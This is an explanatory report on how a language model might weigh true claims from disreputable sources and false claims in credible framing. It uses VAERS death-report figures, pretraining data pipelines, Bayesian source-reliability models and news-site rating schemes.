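# How language models should weigh accurate content in low-credibility framing

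## Claims, framing and sources: what a language model is given to read

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to write new text. Much of that text comes from the web, which mixes accurate and false statements, sometimes in the same paragraph. Historians, judges and journalists have long asked how much a source's reputation should count for or against a single statement. The same question arises when developers train a language model, and whenever someone gives the model a document and asks a question that depends on it.

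In this report, a claim is a single statement that can be true or false, considered apart from the text around it. A low-credibility source is one whose past statements have often been false or misleading, though any particular claim from it may still be true.

### Two documents

Imagine an article on a fringe health site arguing that COVID-19 vaccines are deadly. Its main evidence is that by 29 December 2021 the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a US government database of health problems that occur after vaccination, had received 10,483 reports of death following COVID-19 vaccination. The number is correct. *Scary Reports of Deaths Following COVID-19 Vaccination Aren’t What They Seem*, an article from the Missouri hospital system MU Health Care, gives the same figure and credits it to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which runs VAERS with the Food and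 Drug Administration (FDA). The fringe site is invented, but FactCheck.org's *What VAERS Can and Can’t Do* describes real posts that present VAERS data as a count of "COVID vaccine deaths".

The other document is a discharge note, the summary that a hospital writes when a patient goes home. The note is real except for one line that researchers added, which recommends that patients with bleeding from esophagitis, an inflammation of the gullet, "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms". Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the New York medical school where some of the researchers work, presents the note as one of many documents used to test how often language models pass on false medical advice.

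A reader who went by appearances would throw out a correct figure and follow unsafe advice.

### Claim, selection and conclusion

A reader can accept or reject the vaccine article's claims, the writer's selection of those claims, and the conclusion the writer draws from them.

The claim that VAERS had received 10,483 reports of death is different from the claim that 10,483 people died, or that the vaccine killed them. The figure establishes only that the reports exist. Anyone can file one, and VAERS accepts every report without judging whether the vaccine caused the event, according to the official guide to interpreting the data. James Laidler, an anesthesiologist, once reported that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Hulk. The report entered the database and was removed only because someone from VAERS contacted him and he agreed to delete it. Obvious hoaxes make up less than 1% of reports,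 according to FactCheck.org.

The selection is the set of true statements the writer chose to include, and it matters mainly for what it leaves out. The fringe article leaves out two facts that MU Health Care includes. The first is the number of doses, more than 469 million, which makes the 10,483 reports about one for every 45,000 doses (0.0022%). The second is that health care providers must report events they learn of, even when the events clearly have nothing to do with vaccination.

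Sometimes even a careful reader cannot find the fact needed to interpret an accurate count. Susan Ellenberg, a biostatistician who oversaw VAERS at the FDA from 1993 to 2004, told FactCheck.org about a campaign against "hot lots", the vaccine batches with the most reports of adverse events. A batch of 100,000 doses will normally collect more reports than a batch of 3,000, but manufacturers keep batch sizes confidential.

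A count of reports of deaths after vaccination cannot support the conclusion that the vaccines are deadly, because when hundreds of millions of people receive any injection, some will die of other causes in the following weeks. To find out whether a vaccine adds to those deaths, investigators need to compare vaccinated people with similar people who did not get the vaccine. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a separate system that draws on electronic health records, lets them do this.

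A reader can therefore accept the figure but object to the selection and reject the conclusion. Framing is everything around a claim that shapes how a reader interprets it: selection, emphasis, wording, stated conclusions and labels. The vaccine article is also an example of recontextualization, the reuse of accurate material from a reliable source to argue for a conclusion that the material does not support.

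People can recontextualize accurate information without being dishonest. Heather Simpson, who became an anti-vaccine influencer, sometimes copied quotations straight from VAERS reports into her posts. She told PolitiFact that, "not knowing the context", she found it hard to believe anything but the vaccines was to blame. Even recent, well-known numbers can mislead when they lack context. In May 2025 the CDC and FDA began publishing follow-up reports alongside the first report on each case, which enlarged the public files. A post announcing a sudden jump in the number of published reports would have been accurate but badly misleading, because the added reports concerned events already in the system.

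The hospital note, by contrast, has the framing one would expect of a discharge note but contains a false claim. This resembles laundering, which is passing a false or unsupported claim through a reputable page, format or citation so that its origin is hidden. Here the researchers did it as a test.

People disagree about how much misinformation follows the pattern of the vaccine article. Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media* argues that outlets from the New York Times to the conspiracy site Infowars rarely invent facts, and deceive mostly by choosing which true facts to report. One of its cases is an Infowars article about the 2012 school shooting in Connecticut, headlined "FBI Says No One Killed At Sandy Hook". Infowars took the FBI's crime table for that year, which does list zero murders in the town, as evidence that the massacre never happened.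 The table left out the killings because it drew on reports from local police, and the state police had investigated the shooting.

The essay examines eight cases that its readers proposed as counterexamples, so it doesn't measure how often each kind of deception occurs. It also concedes that one Infowars article contains a fake history of the Illuminati. The Sandy Hook headline is arguably itself false, since a zero in a table is not a statement by the FBI that nobody died. Whether an outlet "made something up" depends partly on how finely the reader divides its text into claims.

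The same difficulty arises when reputable outlets attribute claims to a source. Astral Codex Ten cites a New York Times story about an Iraqi defector who described secret weapons facilities. The defector did give that account, but later reporting suggested that he was lying. A model that learns his claim without the attribution learns something that is probably false from a story that accurately reported what he said.

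### Pretraining

Text reaches a language model by three main routes, and each preserves different information about where the text came from. The first route is pretraining, which is the initial and by far the largest stage of training. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that came next in the text becomes slightly more probable. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of tokens. The procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true. If the line about cold milk appeared in the training text, the algorithm would make the model better at predicting it, just as it would for a correct instruction.

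The usual raw material is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that *AICC* (2025), a paper about building training text from it, calls the "de facto foundation" of large pretraining collections. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented model, Common Crawl supplied the majority of the pretraining text. A web page arrives there as HTML, the code that tells a browser how to lay the page out, and developers have to turn it into plain text first. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, describe a typical sequence:

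- Extraction software keeps the main body of each page and drops headers, footers and advertisements.
- A program removes exact copies, which in this case cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.
- A blacklist of web addresses removes spam and adult sites.
- Rules and a small scoring model discard badly formed or badly written text.

Preparing web pages for training can remove several clues to their reliability. A site's name, its slogan or a notice that the page is satire may sit in the header or footer, which text extraction can strip out. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) shows that the choice of extraction software also affects which pages survive later filters. Where the same text appears on a newspaper's site and on a fringe site, removing exact copies leaves one version, and the model gets no sign that the other existed.

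Developers use web addresses at this stage, but for their own sorting. Li and colleagues' blacklist targets spam and adult content, not unreliable news or health sites. Their scoring model rates documents on nine qualities, including coherence, logic, educational value and safety, but not factual accuracy. A fluent, well-organized article that makes false claims about vaccine deaths could plausibly pass.

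Next, the software has to feed the documents to the model, a step that *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes for a small open model. The software used there joins the documents, with a separator token after each one, and cuts the result into windows of 4,097 tokens. A window may hold the end of one document and the start of an unrelated one. A long article may be split across two windows, with its title and opening paragraph in one and its later claims in the next. Some developers avoid part of this problem by starting every window with a new document.

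In the standard setup, which *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) uses as its baseline, each document begins with a marker but has no source label (a web address or publisher's name). In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) write that people adjust their understanding to the source, whereas language models "process all content as equivalent samples". Their example is Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, who appears online both in biographies and in a meme reading "Tim doesn't cook anymore".

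"Equivalent" is slightly too strong if it means that a model cannot tell the two apart, because vocabulary, tone and layout survive extraction, and a model can learn that jokes and biographies continue differently. Pretraining text also includes pages about other sites, so a model may learn that Infowars has a poor reputation without learning which of its training documents came from Infowars.

Collections built from Common Crawl tend to store each document's web address alongside its text, so developers can put the address back. Training a model on documents with a source label or other description beside the text is called metadata conditioning. Gao and colleagues write the site's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, above the document. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, add the country and continent to the full address of each news article. They note that the address also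 identifies the outlet, and that this information is lost when developers reduce a collection to plain text. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that the domain usually reflects a page's format and quality, while the rest of the address usually reflects its topic.

### Fine-tuning and retrieval

Fine-tuning continues a model's training in much the same way, but on a smaller set of texts that developers choose for a purpose, such as example conversations that teach the model to answer questions helpfully. Developers decide what each example contains, so a question-and-answer pair about vaccine safety might name a source or only state the answer. If the writer of the example took a claim from a dubious page and left out the citation, the model receives the claim in the same form as any other correct answer. Synthetic document fine-tuning, a variant that researchers use for experiments, trains the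 model on machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true.

In retrieval, a search system fetches documents that seem relevant to a user's question, and software adds them to the model's prompt, the text the model responds to, without any training. Chatbots that search the web work this way. A hospital assistant that receives a patient's discharge note is in much the same position, though nobody had to search for the note. Retrieved documents usually keep a source label with a title, a web address, and perhaps a publisher and date. So a model may learn from the fringe article in pretraining without its address, then be given the same article years later with the address attached.

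A model given the address may not be able to use it well. A label in the prompt is more text, and its effect depends on what the model learned about such labels during training. To test this, Mukherjee and colleagues trained some models with labels and some without, then tested both kinds with and without labels in the prompt.

Even a label that the model understands applies to a whole document, and a domain rating is a credibility score for an entire website. The discharge note would correctly carry the name of a real hospital, and the line about milk would still be false. The note's provenance would expose that line. Provenance is the recorded history of a document, including who made it, when, from what, and what changed afterwards. A web address gives only a small part of that history, the place where someone found the page.

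### The two errors

A credulity error is accepting a false claim when the available evidence about its source or content should have raised doubts. Repeating the advice about cold milk is a credulity error if the model's medical knowledge gave it reason to doubt the advice. A reader who believes a false claim in a credible source, with no available evidence against it, has been unlucky but has not necessarily reasoned badly.

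Over-discounting means rejecting or omitting a true, well-supported claim because its source has a poor reputation. A model over-discounts if, because an anti-vaccine site quoted the figure of 10,483 reports, it tells a user the figure is fabricated or leaves it out of an answer about what VAERS had received. Omission is harder for the user to notice than rejection. Rejecting the article's conclusion is not over-discounting, because the conclusion was not well supported.

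A rule based only on reputation reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reads 100 claims from poorly rated sites, 60 of them true, and 100 from well-rated sites, 95 of them true, and that evidence exists to settle every claim. A model that accepts everything makes 45 credulity errors and never over-discounts. A model that rejects everything from the poorly rated sites makes only 5 credulity errors but rejects 60 true claims. The 5 remaining errors are cases like the hospital note, which more suspicion of fringe sites would not prevent. The model could also start doubting well-rated sources, but it would then reject some of their 95 true claims. Probability theory gives a way to balance the two errors for a particular claim, but a blanket rule will make some errors of one kind or the other.

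VAERS was designed to catch as many real problems as possible, even if it also collects many reports of harmless coincidences. Ellenberg wrote in 1997 that in its design "sensitivity takes precedence over specificity". In June 1999 it held ten reports of intussusception, a blockage of the intestine, in infants who had received RotaShield, the first rotavirus vaccine. Ten unverified reports are weak evidence, but they were enough to start an investigation. The CDC suspended the vaccine the next month, and the manufacturer recalled it after other studies confirmed the problem. VAERS also picked up myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart that is a rare side effect of the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines. Anyone who had learned to dismiss VAERS reports because anti-vaccine groups often cite them would have dismissed these warnings too.

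The agencies can keep such a permissive database because they check suspicious patterns in systems with better data, such as the Vaccine Safety Datalink. Most of the patterns turn out not to reflect a real problem. New evidence about the claim can reduce both errors at once, which moving the threshold on a site's reputation cannot do. A language model with access to search could do something similar with the fringe article by looking up the figure in VAERS, finding the number of doses and reading the official guide. With only the article and the site's name, a model has to rely on what it already knows about vaccines and the site.

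## What probability theory says about a claim from a doubtful source

Bayes' rule combines what a reader knows about a claim with what it knows about the source. The reader starts with a prior, the probability it gives the claim before seeing what the source asserts. It then estimates how likely the source was to make the assertion if the claim is true, and how likely if the claim is false. The first estimate divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives new odds, which convert to the posterior, the probability the reader should give the claim afterwards.

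Both likelihoods are hard to guess directly when the source is doubtful. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann build them from simpler parts. Their paper *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* does this for laboratory instruments that may be faulty, and their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology* applies the same model to witnesses.

### The reliability formula

The formula has three inputs:

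- h is the prior probability of the claim.
- r is the probability that the source is reliable. A reliable source, in this model, asserts the claim if it is true and denies it if it is false, without exception.
- a is the probability that an unreliable source asserts the claim anyway. An unreliable source's assertions have no connection with the truth, so a is the same whether the claim is true or false.

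If the claim is true, a reliable source will certainly assert it and an unreliable one will do so with probability a. Together that makes r + (1 − r)a. If the claim is false, only an unreliable source would assert it, with probability (1 − r)a overall. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(claim, given the assertion) = h(r + (1 − r)a) / [h(r + (1 − r)a) + (1 − h)(1 − r)a]

Suppose the reader gives a claim a prior of 0.3 and sets a at 0.5. A poor source, with r = 0.2, would assert the claim 60% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises the probability of the claim from 0.3 to about 0.39. For a good source, with r = 0.9, the likelihoods are 95% and 5%, and the ratio of 19 raises the probability to about 0.89.

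Real outlets are neither infallible nor random. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, defend the simplification as a minimal picture of a source the reader knows almost nothing about. But if a source asserts a claim, denies it, then asserts it again, it can't be reliable in the model's sense, so r falls to zero and the reader goes back to the prior. By the same logic, one proven error would discredit everything on a website that publishes thousands of claims. r is better read as the chance that the source is reliable about this claim, or at least this subject.

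The value of a also depends on the claim. An anti-vaccine site would probably say that a new vaccine is dangerous whether or not it was. If a is 0.95, hearing this from a site with r = 0.2 raises the probability that the vaccine is dangerous only from 0.30 to 0.35. If the same site concedes that a popular rumor about the vaccine is false, which an unreliable anti-vaccine site would rarely do, a might be 0.05. With the same r and prior, the probability that the rumor is false then rises from 0.30 to 0.72. Knowing only that the site is "20% reliable" is therefore not enough to work out how much either claim should change a reader's estimate.

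An assertion is also evidence about the source. The revised reliability is hr / (hr + (1 − r)a). In the example with the poor source, r drops from 0.20 to 0.13 because the source has asserted something the reader thought unlikely. Merdes and colleagues illustrate this with Anna, who sees an acquaintance endorse the claim that childhood vaccines cause autism. Anna should then trust the acquaintance less, but she should also raise her probability for the claim somewhat, particularly if she had thought the acquaintance highly reliable.

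Under this formula, trust in a source rises only when h is greater than a, that is, when the claim is more likely to be true than an unreliable source is to make it. Correctly stating a well-known fact, such as the date of Christmas, should barely change r, because unreliable sites also get it right and a is therefore close to 1.

### Independent sources and copies

Two sources are independent, in Bovens and Hartmann's sense, if hearing a claim from one doesn't change the chance of hearing it from the other once the reader knows whether the claim is true. A site that reprints everything fails this test because it will reprint the first article whether the claim is true or false, so the second appearance has a likelihood ratio of 1.

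The table continues the example, with h = 0.3 and a = 0.5.

| What the reader has seen | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|
| One assertion from a source with r = 0.2 | 0.39 |
| The same assertion and a known copy of it | 0.39 |
| The same assertion and a second one that has an even chance of being a copy | 0.42 |
| Assertions from two independent sources with r = 0.2 | 0.49 |
| Ten assertions, all copies, that the reader takes for independent | 0.96 |

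The credulity error in the last row comes entirely from miscounting. The prompt experiments examine how language models respond to repetition.

The same arithmetic shows how a claim can be laundered in a single step. Suppose a respected outlet, to which the reader assigns r = 0.9, reprints the poor source's claim without checking it or saying where it came from. The reader will assign the claim a probability of 0.89, but a reader who knew its origin should assign 0.39. The outlet earned its reputation through its own reporting, and it did none for this claim. The reader therefore needs to know where the claim came from to use the right source's r.

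A copy can still carry information if the copier was selective. Suppose an editor reprints 80% of the true stories that arrive and 40% of the false ones. A reprint has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability that the story is true from 0.39 to 0.56, which is more than a second poor but independent source would add. The philosopher Alvin Goldman held that agreement among sources that are not independent adds nothing. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle "is not in general true", and says that its failure matters for how people should treat rumors. The editor example supports Coady, but only if there is some reason to think the editor is more likely to reprint true stories than false ones.

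Bovens and Hartmann also compare two independent instruments with one instrument that takes the measurement twice. With r = 0.2 and a = 0.5, two positive results from the single instrument give a probability of 0.46, slightly less than the 0.49 from two instruments. If a is 0.1, the single instrument does better, with 0.92 against 0.84, because an unreliable instrument seldom gives a positive result, so two positives from the same instrument are good evidence that it works. In general, two independent sources do better when 2(1 − r)(1 − a) is less than 1. This result assumes a fresh measurement each time, so it does not apply to a website whose second post is written from the first, even when both come from the same author.

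Independent agreement on an unlikely story deserves more weight than agreement on a likely one. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of Bovens and Hartmann's book, discusses this as "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. Suppose two independent witnesses, each with r = 0.2, name the same culprit, and an unreliable witness would pick a name at random. With two equally likely suspects, the probability that they are right is 0.69. With 100 suspects it is 0.87, even though the named person began at 1%, because two random guessers would hardly ever pick the same name. On the web, though, copying can also produce an exact match in an odd detail. Two sites that both give a figure of 10,483 probably didn't invent it separately, but they may have taken it from the same place.

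Full independence and full copying are easier to analyze than the cases between them, such as news sites that share a wire service or a political outlook. The even chance of copying in the table represents these cases only crudely. Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, criticizes the model for its treatment of independence and for assuming that unreliable sources are random.

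### Sources that are worse than chance

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the worst possible source makes assertions at random, so they don't change the prior. Some sources might be worse than random. Merdes and colleagues give the example of a measuring instrument whose scale is reversed, so that it shows "hot" when it is cold. A propagandist might likewise choose claims because they are false.

Merdes and colleagues compare the model with one by the philosopher Erik Olsson that allows for this. In Olsson's model, the reader considers a range of possible accuracies for the source, from always right, through chance, to always wrong. If m is the average of that range, one assertion changes the prior h to mh / (mh + (1 − m)(1 − h)). With h = 0.3, an m of 0.6 gives 0.39, the same result as for the poor source above. An m of 0.2 gives 0.10, so the assertion lowers the reader's confidence in the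 claim.

This option is easy to misuse, because a source that is usually wrong is not necessarily worse than chance. Suppose a gossip site specializes in unlikely stories. Before the site runs a story, the story has about a 5% chance of being true, but 20% of the stories it runs turn out to be true. The site is wrong 80% of the time, yet a story is about four times as likely to be true once the site has run it. A source is worse than chance only if it is more likely to assert a claim when the claim is false than when it is true, and a count of its past errors doesn't establish that.

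Reversing a liar's statements is also of limited use. Learning that an answer is false settles a question only when there are two possible answers. If a site lies about which of ten laboratories leaked a virus, rejecting its answer leaves nine. And an outlet that wants people to believe its false stories has good reason to get most other things right.

Olsson's reader can mistake an honest source for a liar and then take its true statements as evidence that they are false. Merdes and colleagues consider it a problem that the reader's starting assumptions can decide whether an assertion counts for or against a claim. They suggest that where systematic liars are rare, ruling out the possibility that a source is one may even make beliefs more accurate. A reader who took the fringe health site for a systematic liar would conclude that the VAERS figure was probably wrong, which is the strongest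 form of over-discounting.

### When the individual statements are true

An article can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Suppose an outlet publishes 20 real cases of a serious reaction to a vaccine, and the reader wants to know whether the reaction occurs in 2 or 20 people per million. If 100 million people have had the vaccine, there are about 200 cases at the lower rate and 2,000 at the higher. An outlet that searches for cases can find 20 at either rate, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the article gives almost no evidence about which rate is correct.

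The same 20 genuine cases would mean something quite different if they had been found by following one million vaccinated people chosen at random. Researchers would then expect 2 cases at the lower rate and 20 at the higher. If cases occur independently, finding exactly 20 would favor the higher rate by more than a trillion to one.

Selected cases can be informative when there are few to select from. If only 5 million people had received the vaccine, the lower rate would produce about 10 cases in all, and there would be only about a 0.3% chance that 20 or more existed for the outlet to find. A single selected case, if properly confirmed, can also show that something happens at all.

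Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, makes the general point with a coin. Eliezer Yudkowsky writes about rationality and AI, and the essay is also on the website Read the Sequences. The coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The probability that the coin favors heads "could be almost anything", depending on how the speaker chose what to report. The essay leaves out the numbers, but they are easy to work out:

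- If the speaker chose those three flips before seeing the results, the probability is 0.89.
- If the speaker wanted to suggest heads, and would have reported three heads whenever there were at least three, it is 0.59.
- If the speaker always lists every head, it is 0.06, because the other seven flips must have been tails.

So when updating on a claim, the reader should account for how the speaker chooses what to say. For the vaccine article, that means asking what the site would have published if the vaccine were safe. If it would have published much the same article, the article shouldn't change the reader's view of the vaccine's safety.

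In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analyzes what happens when both sides understand this. A seller has several pieces of data about a product and may hide some but not falsify any. If the buyer can detect that something is missing, they should assume the worst about it. If buyers instead assumed that missing data was average, sellers with better data would reveal it. Silence would then indicate below-average data, so the better sellers among those still silent would reveal theirs too. In equilibrium, the seller reveals everything relevant to the purchase.

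Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of items. The seller reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer infers that the rest are no better than the weakest item reported. This is a useful rule for reading a one-sided article, but it requires knowing how many items there are, and a reader of the vaccine article usually doesn't know how many cases the writer passed over. The inference also assumes that the seller has seen the missing data. Heather Simpson, the influencer who copied quotations from VAERS without knowing the context, had never seen the missing comparison, so she could not have been hiding it.

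Selection need not destroy information if the reader knows how the data were selected. In *Strategic sample selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) compare the highest values from a larger sample with the same number of random values, and find that the selected values can be more or less informative, depending on how the data are distributed. Selection can help, for example, when measurement errors are normally distributed. The highest of 100 readings is then far above the true value, but by a fairly predictable amount. It varies less than half as much as a single random reading, so anyone who knows it is the highest of 100 can correct for the bias and get a better estimate than a random reading would give. Someone who mistakes it for a random reading gets a much worse estimate.

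Another remedy is to hear from the other side. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examine whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts, as is commonly believed. They find that a well-informed and suitably skeptical decision maker may not need the competition, and that it is not generally enough for a naive or ill-informed one. It helps most when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because the decision maker then needs less knowledge and skill. An anti-vaccine site and the official guide to VAERS might provide that sort of competition, but ten anti-vaccine sites would not.

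Selection is a reason for caution, but Yudkowsky warns against using it as an excuse to dismiss any unwelcome fact. Someone who already knows the best arguments for their own side has no reason to imagine that there are others they haven't heard, so they still have to account for the fact. A one-sided case can also be evidence against its own conclusion if it is weak. In the discussion below the essay, Yudkowsky says that a listener's confidence in a clever advocate's claim should rise with each good point and drop when the advocate stops, because the listener then knows that there are no more. If the people who run a site about the dangers of a vaccine have searched for years and can offer only a few weak cases, their article is modest evidence that the vaccine is safe.

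### Whether content should replace reputation

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim solely by its origin. Bovens and Hartmann's formula helps distinguish this fallacy from legitimate suspicion. If r is zero, the posterior equals the prior, so a worthless source gives no reason to believe or disbelieve a claim. A reader who lowers a claim's probability from 30% to 10% after seeing it on a disreputable site has made a mistake, unless there is evidence that the site is worse than chance. Evidence from elsewhere also keeps its full weight, so the CDC's own records support the VAERS figure no matter who quotes it.

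Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) argues that a source's reputation should matter very little once the reader can examine the reasons for a claim. If a famous geologist and a delinquent teenager each make a surprising claim about rocks, it is reasonable to believe the geologist and doubt the teenager. But if both then give equally good technical arguments, with references that check out, the geologist keeps at best a small advantage.

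The essay explains this with a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the sidewalk slippery 90% of the time it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night doesn't change that estimate. The sprinkler "screens off" the night because night affects the sidewalk only through the sprinkler. In the same way, the truth of a claim tends to produce good arguments for it, and good arguments lead experts to believe it. Someone who has fully understood the arguments therefore has little left to learn from the experts' belief.

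Yudkowsky's claim applies only when the reader can follow the argument, which is otherwise just "impressive noises". A good authority also always has some advantage, because they are more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out. The economist Robin Hanson replied beneath the post that complete technical arguments are rarely presented to people who can understand them, and that people often present only a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but maintained that people generally defer too much to authority when they can partly evaluate the argument. He made an exception for global warming, because there are so many relevant observations that checking them personally is even less promising than choosing an authority.

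A reader who joined the discussion in 2024 thought that people now usually make the opposite error. The reader's reasons were that popular cranks are skilled debaters, their audiences overestimate their own ability to follow technical arguments, and a partial check can miss a single flaw that invalidates an argument.

Much of this dispute depends on how well the reader can tell good arguments from bad ones, an ability that can be expressed as a likelihood ratio. The earlier claim had a probability of 0.39 from the poor source and 0.89 from the good one. If the reader checks the supporting evidence, and the check is 100 times as likely to succeed if the claim is true, a success raises these probabilities to 0.98 and over 0.99, so the source hardly matters. If the reader can judge only whether the argument sounds convincing, and good arguments sound convincing 90% of the time and bad ones 80%,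 a convincing argument raises them only to 0.42 and 0.90, so the result still depends almost entirely on the source's reputation. Yudkowsky's conclusion holds for a reader who can check the evidence, while the objection from 2024 describes one who can judge only how the argument sounds.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, discusses the second reader's situation. A novice who faces two disagreeing experts knows too little about the subject to judge between them, and must look for evidence about the experts themselves. Goldman compares this to a juror who did not see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. In another example, someone sitting in a parked car with closed eyes hears a voice describing the passing traffic. The listener can reasonably believe the descriptions until they look up and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Facts like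 these are much better evidence about a particular statement than the speaker's general reputation. Goldman also distinguishes experts from people who merely have a reputation for expertise.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) agrees that novices have little hope of settling the issue themselves, because experts have a large advantage from their training. A language model is neither clearly a novice nor clearly an expert. It may know enough pharmacology to reject the advice about cold milk without considering who gave it, but be able to judge a report of last night's council meeting only by its source.

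Content and reputation also interact. Ulrike Hahn, Adam Harris and Adam Corner argued in 2009 that a Bayesian reader shouldn't treat them as separate considerations to add up. Bovens and Hartmann's original model shows why. There the source doesn't assert the main claim directly but reports a piece of evidence for it, as when a doctor passes on a laboratory result. Let strong evidence be nine times as likely if the claim is true (90% against 10%), and weak evidence one and a half times as likely (60% against 40%). With h = 0.3 and a = 0.5 as before, the claim's probability becomes:

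| | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Source with r = 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Source with r = 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

Stronger evidence raises the probability by 0.34 when the good source reports it and by 0.05 when the poor source does, because the reader doubts that the poor source's evidence exists. Looking up the laboratory result removes that doubt, and strong evidence then gives a probability of 0.79 whichever source supplied it.

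### What the reader has to estimate

To use any of this, the reader has to judge how probable the text would be if the claim were true, and how probable it would be if the claim were false. The inputs to that judgment are hard to estimate, for different reasons.

The prior should reflect everything the reader knew before seeing the source and nothing learned from it. A person can usually separate the two, but a language model's prior comes largely from its training text, which may already contain the page a search has just retrieved, or a dozen copies of it. Treating that page as new evidence would then count it twice.

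The best way to estimate r is to compare a source's past statements with known outcomes, as manufacturers do with pregnancy tests. Domain ratings are a rough attempt at this for websites. Where outcomes are unknown, the reader can judge the source by how well it agrees with what the reader already believes, which Merdes and colleagues call expectation-based updating. This can badly mislead the reader about a good source. Suppose a claim is true but the reader gives it a probability of only 0.05, and a source with r = 0.9 and a = 0.5 asserts it. The reader's probability for the claim improves to 0.50, but trust in the source falls from 0.90 to 0.47 because the reader had thought the claim unlikely.

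Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither Olsson's model nor Bovens and Hartmann's solves the problem of establishing a source's reliability from its testimony alone. They also point out that a reader who updates h and r after each assertion and forgets the earlier ones will reach conclusions that depend on the order in which the assertions arrived. To avoid this, the reader would have to remember everything the source has said and recalculate from the beginning, which they consider unrealistic.

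Records for estimating *a* rarely exist, because *a* concerns what an unreliable source would have said about this particular claim. Judging whether sources are independent requires knowing where their information came from, and correcting for selection requires some idea of what the writer left out.

Together, these uncertainties leave a wide range of possible posteriors, even for a single assertion. If the prior is 0.3 and the reader knows only that r is between 0.1 and 0.4 and a is between 0.3 and 0.8, the posterior could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.58. Knowing r exactly would narrow that range but not eliminate it, because a varies between claims on the same site.

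## Studies of the web: how well a site's reputation predicts what its pages say

Applying the reliability formula to a website requires a value for r, the chance that the source is reliable. The obvious way to estimate r is from the site's domain rating, and many researchers also assign that rating to each article on the site. *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024* (2025) describes article-level ratings as preferable but uses website ratings because rating tens of thousands of articles by hand is so difficult. This method works only if a page is usually about as reliable as the rest of its site.

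### How a site gets its rating

The best-known ratings come from checklists. NewsGuard, whose customers include AI developers, covers more than 35,000 news sources in its *News Reliability Ratings*. Its journalists give each source a score from 0 to 100 based on nine criteria. *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024) lists the points for some of them: 22 for not repeatedly publishing false content, 18 for gathering and presenting information responsibly, and 12.5 each for correcting errors and for separating news from opinion. Other criteria include avoiding deceptive headlines and disclosing ownership.

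NewsGuard treats a score below 60 as a failure to meet basic standards. A site that repeatedly published false content but met every other criterion would score 78. A site that published nothing false could still score 57 if it lost the points for responsible reporting, corrections and separating news from opinion. Such cases are probably rare, since careless sites tend to fail several criteria at once, but they show that the score measures journalistic practice as a whole, not just accuracy. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), which uses NewsGuard scores to study misinformation on social media, states that the scores do not measure the factual accuracy of individual articles.

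Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), another rating organization, reviews at least 10 headlines and 5 stories from each outlet, according to *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia* (2022). A sample of that size can identify an outlet that often publishes falsehoods, but will usually miss one that does so occasionally. If one story in 20 contained a false claim, five stories chosen at random would contain no false claims 77% of the time.

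Other ratings combine several signals automatically. In *CRED-1*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) start with two public lists of doubtful sites, OpenSources.co and the Iffy.news index, which together contain 2,672 domains. They sort the sites into categories such as "fake", "conspiracy" and "mixed", choosing the less credible category where the lists disagree. They then combine the category with other signals into a score between 0 and 1.

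| Signal | Weight | Sites with data | How it affects the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 0.50 | 100% | From 0 for "fake" through 0.5 for "mixed" to 1 for "reliable" |
| Iffy.news score | 0.15 | 76% | Enters unchanged |
| Number of fact-checked claims | 0.15 | 2.5% | 0.82 for one claim, close to 0 for 50 or more |
| Popularity | 0.05 | 26% | Higher for more popular sites |
| Age of the domain | 0.05 | 87% | Rises until the domain is 20 years old |

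If a signal is missing, its weight goes to the category, so most of the score still comes from the people who made the original lists. The automatic signals are weak. Half of the domains with a known age are at least 14 years old, so Loth and colleagues conclude that age is not a strong sign of misinformation. Their formula still gives older sites a little extra credit. The fact-check count depends on where fact-checkers looked. They had reviewed 52 claims linked to trump.news but only 8 linked to Infowars, and none for 97.5% of the sites.

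CRED-1 is almost entirely a list of sites with known problems, so Loth and colleagues warn users to treat a site missing from it as unknown rather than reliable.

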